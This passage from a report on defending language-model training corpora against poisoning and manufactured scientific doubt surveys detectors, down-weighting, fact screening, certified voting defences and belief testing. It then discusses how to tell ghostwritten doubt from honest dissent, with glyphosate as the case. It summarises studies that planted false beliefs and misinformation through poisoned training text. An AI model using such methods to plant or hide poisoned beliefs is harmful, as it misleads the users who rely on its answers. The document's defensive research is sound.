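Researchers have published little on how well this works in a training corpus. The closest tests used software that looks for unusual documents, and the results were mixed. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three such detectors on 100 poisoned and 5,040 harmless examples. Most versions found none of the poisoned ones. The best scored 0.378 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of poisoned examples found with the share of flags that were correct. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a newer filter, which compares items across a corpus and found most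 of the poison in 19 attacks. The test data included more than text, so the result may not apply to articles about science.

A developer could also look for pages that seem machine-written. Slocum and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to rate the synthetic documents they had used to plant false facts. The model rated most of them as highly artificial, yet training on the same documents had changed its beliefs. Being able to recognise artificial text when asked therefore does not protect a model during training. The developer would have to remove the text before training, which would also remove the work of honest people who write with a chatbot.

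Coordination doesn't prove deception either, since hundreds of newspapers print the same agency story and health authorities issue joint warnings. This kind of search would also miss three ghostwritten reviews published years apart, in different journals and under different scientists' names.

### Less weight for reader comments

Graf and colleagues propose three ways to protect a corpus from planted comments, none of which they have tested:

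- Software that extracts text from a page could remove the comments or filter them separately from the article.
- Developers could flag pages that let people post without an account, or give them less weight in training.
- Developers could compare copies of the same page from different crawls and treat it as riskier if new comments have appeared.

The first option looks the most practical. WordPress was present on 85.2 per cent of the pages with comments in the researchers' larger sample, so rules for that platform could cover most of them. It would also discard useful text, since comment sections contain corrections and first-hand knowledge. Comparing crawls would flag almost any site with an active readership.

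Lower weights help only when a campaign uses different channels from its opponents. Suppose 100 campaign comments compete with 900 honest articles, and the developer gives comments a tenth of their normal weight. The campaign's share of the training text falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent:

(100 × 0.1) / (100 × 0.1 + 900) ≈ 0.011

If the campaign had published 100 journal papers against 900 honest ones, giving journals less weight would reduce both sides by the same proportion and leave the campaign's share at 10 per cent.

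### Checking claims against known facts

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* notes that having experts read a training corpus is impractical and far too expensive. At one minute per document, one expert would need about 26,000 working years to read the 3.15 billion documents in the final Dolma 3 mix.

Alber and colleagues, who planted vaccine misinformation in The Pile, automated the checking with a biomedical knowledge graph. The graph is a database of relationships between medical terms, such as which drug treats which disease. Their software compared the claims in a model's answers with the graph and flagged any it could not confirm. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the software caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful answers, and 81.3 per cent of its flags were correct.

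This is a good result for outright falsehoods, but the software screened answers, not training text. It would also work poorly against a doubt campaign, because a falsely balanced answer about smoking does not contradict a graph that records smoking as a cause of lung cancer.

A graph built from the medical literature can also contain the campaign's own claims. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues, investigated whether malicious machine-written text could corrupt such a graph. A ghostwritten review would pose the same risk.

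A language model can also judge the claims. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared post-training data that a model had filtered by its own judgement with data that researchers had checked against documents. The model's selection contained fewer confirmed claims, but training on it produced more accurate answers. A developer might therefore not need a perfect reference source. But if a campaign had already influenced the judging model, it would probably keep the campaign's claims.

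### What a 1 per cent false alarm rate means

The share of flagged documents that come from a campaign depends heavily on how rare campaign documents are. Suppose a filter screens one million honest documents and 1,000 campaign documents. It wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest documents and catches 90 per cent of the campaign documents, which would be a very good result.

Campaign documents flagged: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900

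Honest documents flagged: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

Share of flags that are correct: 900 / (900 + 10,000) ≈ 8.3 per cent

About eleven in twelve of the filter's flags are wrong. Even if it caught every campaign document, only 9.1 per cent of its flags would be correct. Alber and colleagues would also get more false alarms than correct flags if harmful answers were as rare as campaign documents are here.

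A developer could delete everything the filter flagged. That would cut the campaign's share from 0.1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent and remove only 1 per cent of the honest text. But that 1 per cent would include a disproportionate number of papers that report no effect or criticise a weak study, because those are the honest papers most likely to resemble a doubt campaign. A model needs them to learn where the evidence is uncertain.

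Having people check the flags would avoid this. At ten minutes each, one person would need about a year to check the 10,900 flagged documents. That is feasible for a corpus of a million documents, but one the size of Dolma 3 would take roughly 3,000 times as long.

The same filter works much better on a narrow subject where campaign text is common. With 90 honest documents and 10 from a campaign, it would flag about nine campaign documents and one honest one, so roughly 90 per cent of its flags would be correct. A developer could therefore copy the two-stage design that O'Brien and colleagues used. A quick keyword search would pick out documents about, say, a particular solvent, and a slower check or a human reader would examine only those.

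### Guarantees that cover a limited number of documents

Filters and detectors can always miss something, but certified defences guarantee mathematically that up to a certain number of bad documents cannot change a particular answer. Most use partition-and-vote training, in which the developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and gives the answer that most of the models choose.

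A bad document can affect only the model trained on it. At worst, it takes one vote from the winning answer and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. The winner is therefore safe from k bad documents if

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up ≥ 2k + 1

If all 500 models agree, the lead is 500 and the guarantee covers 249 bad documents, since 2 × 249 + 1 = 499.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, came close to this limit in practice. They divided 50,000 post-training examples among 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model. The copies had to choose the right software tool for a request. In the median case, an attacker would have had to corrupt at least 249 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the data, to force a wrong choice. But on a single graphics processor, each answer took 150 seconds instead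 of 0.3. Running the copies in parallel would restore the speed but require far more hardware.

The guarantee is much weaker for ordinary prose because there are so many ways to word an answer. In another test, which used 20 models and allowed for nine bad examples, the simplest voting method could guarantee only the first token of the answer, and only for 10 to 46 per cent of prompts, depending on the model.

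Voting can still help where the guarantee doesn't apply. Ghitu and Wicker corrupted 10 per cent of a post-training dataset to plant subjects such as Tesla or immigration in models' answers. The attack succeeded up to 48.9 per cent of the time against a single model, but less than 6 per cent of the time against 20 models voting together.

All these tests involved post-training of small models. Applying the method to pretraining would mean dividing the corpus. Splitting a 10-trillion-token corpus 500 ways would leave 20 billion tokens for each model. That is enough to train a model with 500 million parameters at the 40 tokens per parameter that Graf and colleagues used, but such a model would be far too small for a leading chatbot.

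Even a few ghostwritten papers could exceed the limit of 249 bad documents, because every page that repeats a paper's conclusion counts as another one, and 614 papers cite the Roundup review. Voting is also less reliable on obscure subjects. If a corpus contains only 100 documents about a chemical, at least 400 of the 500 models would learn nothing about it, and their votes would be little better than guesses.

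### Correcting a model after training

Ordinary instruction tuning removed most of the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues had planted in their larger models. A developer who knows of a specific error can also train the model on correct statements about it. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that further training on clean data worked well in one study, but it needs trustworthy data and does not protect against every attack.

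A correction may also be shallower than it looks, as it was for some of the false capitals that Tian and Rizoiu planted. Corrections went deeper when the true statements stayed in the training text, which is a reason to keep honest studies in the corpus even if a filter flags some of them.

Churina and colleagues tried to undo the damage by copying parts of a clean model's internal state into a poisoned one while it processed a question. This restored up to 56.8 per cent of the lost correct answers. The method helps researchers find where in the model a false belief takes effect, but it isn't a practical repair, because a developer with a clean model would use that one instead.

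### Testing what the finished model believes

General tests of a model are unlikely to reveal a planted belief, so a developer has to question the model about the disputed subject itself. The models that Alber and colleagues poisoned did as well as clean ones on standard language benchmarks, and those that Churina and colleagues poisoned still did well on tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend).

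Churina and colleagues did this by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to a true answer and a false one:

log p(true answer) − log p(false answer)

A positive result means the model prefers the true answer. The calculation is quick, so a developer could run it on thousands of questions at many points during training. Frequent tests would be worthwhile because the models' preferences often stayed stable for a long time and then switched suddenly.

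Familiar facts shifted more than specialised ones in these experiments, even though the proportion of false text was the same. Obscure subjects may still be more vulnerable in a real corpus, which contains far less accurate text about them, but developers should test familiar subjects too.

Manufactured doubt is harder to test this way because there is no matched pair of answers. Comparing a model's scores with those of an earlier model would reduce this problem, unless the earlier model had learned from the same campaign.

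Researchers can also look for signs of planted beliefs in a model's internal activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after each was trained on about 40,000 synthetic documents. One set of documents falsely said the US regulator had approved a drug for ALS, a nerve disease. The training left traces that revealed its subject. The traces weakened when the researchers used fewer documents or mixed in unrelated text, though these changes also affected the strength of the planted beliefs. A few papers scattered through a corpus of trillions of tokens would probably leave no readable trace.

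### Bulk text and polished papers

The ratings below are inferences from these tests, since nobody has tried all the defences against one campaign.

| Defence | Against bulk text | Against a few polished papers |
|---|---|---|
| Site blocklists | Strong once someone has identified the sites | No help |
| Quality filters | Remove crude pages but keep fluent ones | No help, and often favour them |
| Duplicate removal | Strong against copies, weak against paraphrases | No help |
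| Coordination checks | Promising but little tested | No help |
| Less weight for comments | Strong, but only for comments | No help |
| Fact screening | Useful for flat falsehoods | Weak when the figures are right and the wording misleads |
| Partition-and-vote training | The number of documents soon exceeds the guarantee | Possible in principle, until other pages repeat the claim |
| Post-training correction | Useful for a known error | Useful for a known error |
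| Belief testing | Useful if someone asks the right question | Useful if someone asks the right question |

A developer can combine several defences against bulk text, each of which makes a campaign more expensive. To evade them, a spam network has to keep setting up new sites, vary its wording and hide its common ownership. These defences would not stop a determined sponsor with a language model, but they should remove most of the crude material.

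A polished paper passes nearly all the same checks because it looks like the text that developers most want to keep. Correction and belief testing remain useful because they target the model's answers, so the developer doesn't need to recognise the paper. Both require the developer to choose subjects in advance, and products whose manufacturers wrote much of the safety literature would be a sensible place to start.

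## Telling manufactured doubt from honest dissent

Any defence that removes or discounts text needs a rule for choosing which text, and a bad rule would silence scientists who honestly disagree with their colleagues. A developer could judge a document by its content, checking whether it contradicts a scientific consensus, or by the conduct behind it, checking whether somebody hid the funding, ghostwrote the paper or published copies under many names.

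### Why contradicting a consensus is a poor test

In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Two Australian researchers, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, argued that bacteria were responsible. Many specialists doubted this for years, but the two were largely right and shared a Nobel Prize in 2005. Miller's *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* uses their theory as an example of a minority view that became the consensus. A filter that removed papers contradicting the consensus of 1984 would have removed their work, but one that removed papers with ghostwriters or hidden sponsors would have kept it, since they openly reported their own research.

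A content rule that removes claims contradicting a well-established consensus would usually remove errors, because most such claims are wrong. But it would help least in a data void, where there may be no consensus to compare a paper with. It would also miss much of what doubt campaigns publish, because papers that only call for more research don't contradict the consensus.

### When dissent harms inquiry

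Philosophers of science have tried to define harmful dissent more precisely. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, begin with the American Enterprise Institute's offer of $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted a major UN climate report. They argue that wanting a particular result is not enough to make research harmful, because scientists often want one. A financial or political motive is not enough either, because the desire for money or fame can lead scientists to try approaches that others neglect. Motives are also hard to prove.

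They propose instead that dissent from a finding harms inquiry if four conditions all hold:

- Wrongly rejecting the finding would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research breaks established scientific standards.
- It avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
- Those two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

One of their examples is bisphenol A, a chemical that can act like the hormone oestrogen. About 90 per cent of government-funded studies of low doses linked it to harmful effects, but none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry-funded studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen. This made a false alarm less likely but a missed danger much more likely, and it broke a standard that an expert panel had set for choosing laboratory animals.

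Biddle and Leuschner think such work slows science because researchers have to keep answering the same bad objections and may become afraid to state their conclusions firmly. A flawed paper attacking Einstein's account of simultaneity would not do this damage. Physicists could ignore it, because no powerful industry would gain from promoting it.

A developer could use three of the conditions to choose which subjects to check more closely, picking those where a mistake would be serious and the public would be harmed while a producer gained. The developer could then apply the condition about standards to individual papers, but this takes an expert who knows, for example, which rats respond to oestrogen.

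### The case against trying to identify bad dissent

De Melo-Martín and Intemann, in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), argue that the usual criteria for identifying inappropriate dissent are flawed and that the usual remedies could make matters worse. They had already called targeting dissent "both misguided and dangerous" in *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*

Financial interests are not a reliable sign of manufactured doubt, because a rule against them would also exclude mainstream scientists, as Furman notes in a review of *The Fight against Doubt*. The book's examples are Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety with investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, a former head of the UN's climate panel with investments in alternative energy.

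The four conditions also miss some clear cases. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or that childhood vaccines are safe, work against the interests of drug companies. As Miller points out, this doesn't refute Biddle and Leuschner, who never claimed their conditions covered every case, but it makes the conditions less useful.

Another objection is that the two sides may disagree about whether anyone has broken a standard. Biddle and Leuschner say that two critics of the "hockey stick" graph of past temperatures discarded a real warming pattern as if it were noise. De Melo-Martín and Intemann reply that what counts as noise can itself be in dispute. Later work supported the graph, but a developer filtering papers at the time would have had to take a side in a statistical argument.

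De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather build trust in science, which they think would let society tolerate much bad dissent. They blame mistrust for the damage in South Africa, where President Thabo Mbeki suspected mainstream AIDS scientists of racism and turned to others outside the mainstream. According to Furman, this led to 330,000 avoidable deaths.

Nash (2018) replies in *In defense of “targeting” some dissent about science* that leaving dissent alone can also be dangerous, so targeting it is sometimes the best option. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* focuses on skewed science and effective publicity, both of which it considers essential to the harm, rather than on motives and consequences.

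Miller proposes three conditions, any one of which would make dissent inappropriate: a politically illegitimate process, an unfair distribution of risks, and a standard of evidence outside any workable range. A study of genetically modified maize is an example of the third. Nearly all the ladybirds that ate it had died after eight days, so in the next experiment the researcher stopped recording after seven and declared the maize safe.

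If the two sides also disagree about which course is riskier, Miller would rely on the consensus, provided that knowledge is the best explanation for it. Signs of this are that supporters of the consensus mean the same things by their terms, draw on several kinds of evidence and come from varied backgrounds. A panel of experts could sensibly look for these signs, but a filter could not detect them by reading one document.

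De Melo-Martín and Intemann make a strong case against any general test of whether dissent is worthwhile, but their case is weaker against a rule about concealment. Emails or court records can sometimes settle the narrower question of whether a company secretly wrote a paper, regardless of whether the paper's conclusion is true. A ghostwritten paper may be right, but it should not count as independent support.

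However, an accusation is not enough to show that doubt is manufactured. Michael Siegel, a tobacco-control researcher who has testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities, criticised other campaigners for exaggerating the immediate effects of second-hand smoke on the heart. He says in *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects* that he was then accused of taking tobacco money and expelled from a tobacco-policy email list. This is his own account, but it shows how a rule based on conduct could exclude honest criticism if it accepted rumours as evidence.

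### Why two agencies disagree about glyphosate

Glyphosate is a harder test than smoking because official bodies still disagree about it. The WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded in 2017 that it is not likely to be carcinogenic. The EPA's *Glyphosate* explains that IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer under any conditions, while the EPA assesses the risk at the exposures it expects. NC State's *EPA Concludes Glyphosate Is Not Likely to Be Carcinogenic to Humans* points out that IARC's categories describe the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk.

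That explains only part of the disagreement. Like IARC, the European Chemicals Agency assesses whether a substance is hazardous in itself, yet the two disagree. The agency reviewed glyphosate again after a study by Italy's Ramazzini Institute reported more tumours in rats at doses that EU rules treat as safe, a finding that Bayer disputes, according to EHN's *Glyphosate safety faces renewed scrutiny after rat cancer study*. Henderson (2026), in *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data*, reports that in September the agency's risk committee reaffirmed its earlier conclusion.

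The agencies also relied on different studies. Benbrook (2019), in *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions*, compared the laboratory tests each agency used to judge whether glyphosate damages genes. The EPA relied mostly on unpublished tests that manufacturers had commissioned, and IARC mostly on peer-reviewed papers. The EPA concentrated on pure glyphosate and on residues in food. IARC gave more weight to the finished weedkillers, which contain other chemicals, and also considered people who spray them at work. The EPA says its 2017 assessment covered farmworkers too and found no risk of concern.

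Benbrook has been a paid expert for plaintiffs suing over Roundup, but his counts show what a rule based on funding would do. For pure glyphosate, he found 52 manufacturers' tests, of which one was positive, and 52 published tests, of which 35 were positive. The share of positive results depends on which tests a developer keeps:

All tests: (1 + 35) / (52 + 52) ≈ 35 per cent

Published tests only: 35 / 52 ≈ 67 per cent

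Manufacturers' tests only: 1 / 52 ≈ 2 per cent

The gap could exist even if the manufacturers' tests were unbiased. More than half of their tests on glyphosate and its products were for mutations in bacteria, whereas nearly all the direct tests for DNA damage came from published papers. Journals may also prefer positive results. Removing either the manufacturers' tests or the published ones would make the evidence look more one-sided than it is.

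### What each rule would remove

The table applies four possible rules to the literature on glyphosate.

| Rule | What it would remove or discount | What it would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts most regulators | IARC's report, the Ramazzini study | The retracted Roundup review |
| Contradicts IARC | The EPA and EU assessments, the Roundup review | IARC's report |
| Comes from anyone with a financial stake | Manufacturers' studies, Benbrook's paper | IARC's report, most university studies |
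| Conceals who wrote or paid for it | The Roundup review | Both agencies' reports, openly funded work on either side |

Each of the two content rules would settle a live scientific dispute by deleting one side of it, and one of them would keep the paper with the worst record of conduct. The rule against concealment works best, although people still dispute how to apply it. In July 2026, sixty-six researchers published an editorial against the retraction, *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026). They say that the long-term studies missing from the review belonged to Monsanto's competitors, and that later assessments which included them reached similar conclusions. If so, the omissions are less suspicious than they looked, but this does not show who wrote the review.

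The editorial's evidence includes the 2015 review led by Helmut Greim, who also signed the editorial. Retraction Watch reports that the critics who sought the retraction accuse the editorial of "citing additional ghostwritten papers". A developer should wait for the result of the publisher's inquiry before treating Greim's review as ghostwritten.

It is also unclear how far a conduct rule should reach. Center for Food Safety (2026) argues in a Supreme Court brief that Monsanto's influence tainted the EPA's own assessment. In 2022, a federal court did overturn the human-health part of the EPA's interim decision on glyphosate. But the EPA says it does not rely directly on review articles and the retraction has no effect on its assessment. Discounting every document that cites a ghostwritten paper would mean discounting much independent work.

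A fair answer to someone who asks whether glyphosate causes cancer, invented for illustration, might run:

Official bodies disagree about whether glyphosate causes cancer. The WHO's cancer agency calls it "probably carcinogenic", a label that reflects the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk. The US EPA and most other regulators have concluded it is unlikely to cause cancer at normal exposures, and the EU's chemicals agency reaffirmed its view in September 2026. The EPA is updating its assessment. The risk from residues in food appears to be low. People who often spray glyphosate are exposed to much more, and the risk to them is more disputed.

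This answer presents two views without false balance because the disagreement is real and the answer explains where it comes from. If the user cited the Roundup review, the chatbot should add that the journal retracted it over evidence of ghostwriting.

### Who would decide

Developers already decide what to remove from training data, mostly in private. They can act quickly, but they have interests of their own. For example, an AI company would be a poor judge of which studies of chatbots' effects on mental health to discount.

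Governments can investigate and compel disclosure, but some have imposed false science. *Protecting Science from Abuse Requires a Broader Form of Outreach* (Chan, Higgins and Porder, 2005) mentions Mbeki and the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics in favour of a theory that suited communist ideology. Governments also try to shape what models learn and retrieve, as China's media controls and the Hanover Institute show. A government that kept an official list of unreliable science could use it to protect its own claims, and the next government would inherit the list.

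Scientific academies have more expertise, but they can be slow and may present a divided field as united. *Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis* discusses a partial remedy, in which expert bodies publish minority reports, much as US Supreme Court judges publish dissents. Users could choose their own filters, but many would probably choose ones that confirmed what they already believed. Furman adds that it often takes technical knowledge just to notice where scientists have made a value judgement.

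Advocacy groups would put pressure on whoever kept the list. Borgert and colleagues object that the Rockefeller Family Fund, which they link to litigation campaigns against industry, paid for the study that led to the Roundup retraction. A rule against "interested" research would let each side exclude the other's work. It would be harder to use a rule against concealment this way, because researchers can protect themselves by disclosing their funding. The concealment rule should apply equally to companies, ministries and environmental charities.

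Several bodies could share the work. Courts, journals and archives could establish who wrote or paid for a document, and developers could apply a published rule to those findings. Developers would also need to publish the resulting list, with reasons, and let the people on it appeal.

### Labels, lower weights and deletion

The penalty should depend on how much damage a mistake would do. Biddle and Leuschner draw on the philosopher Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that we should demand stronger evidence for the safety of a drug than for the quality of a batch of belt buckles. By the same reasoning, a developer should need stronger evidence to delete a paper than to label it.

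Deleting duplicate copies of a press release silences nobody, since one copy remains, but deleting a paper that exists only once is harder to justify. A model trained without the Roundup review, or any discussion of it, could not warn a user who relied on that review. Deletion may also reduce public trust in the developer. *Censorship and Suppression of Covid-19 Heterodoxy* argues that censorship undermines trust in authorities, especially if the hidden information later proves important.

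Giving a paper less weight reduces its influence while keeping some of its content. But users cannot see that the developer has done this, and the model does not learn why the paper is doubtful. A label such as "retracted" or "undisclosed company authorship" gives the reason and keeps the paper's data and arguments available. This matters because even poor dissenting research can provoke useful discussion, as Biddle and Leuschner accept.

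Until researchers test how well labels work in pretraining, developers could both label a paper and give it a lower weight when documents prove concealment. A paper still under investigation, such as Greim's, would need only a label noting the investigation. If the publisher clears the paper, the developer can remove the label before training its next model.
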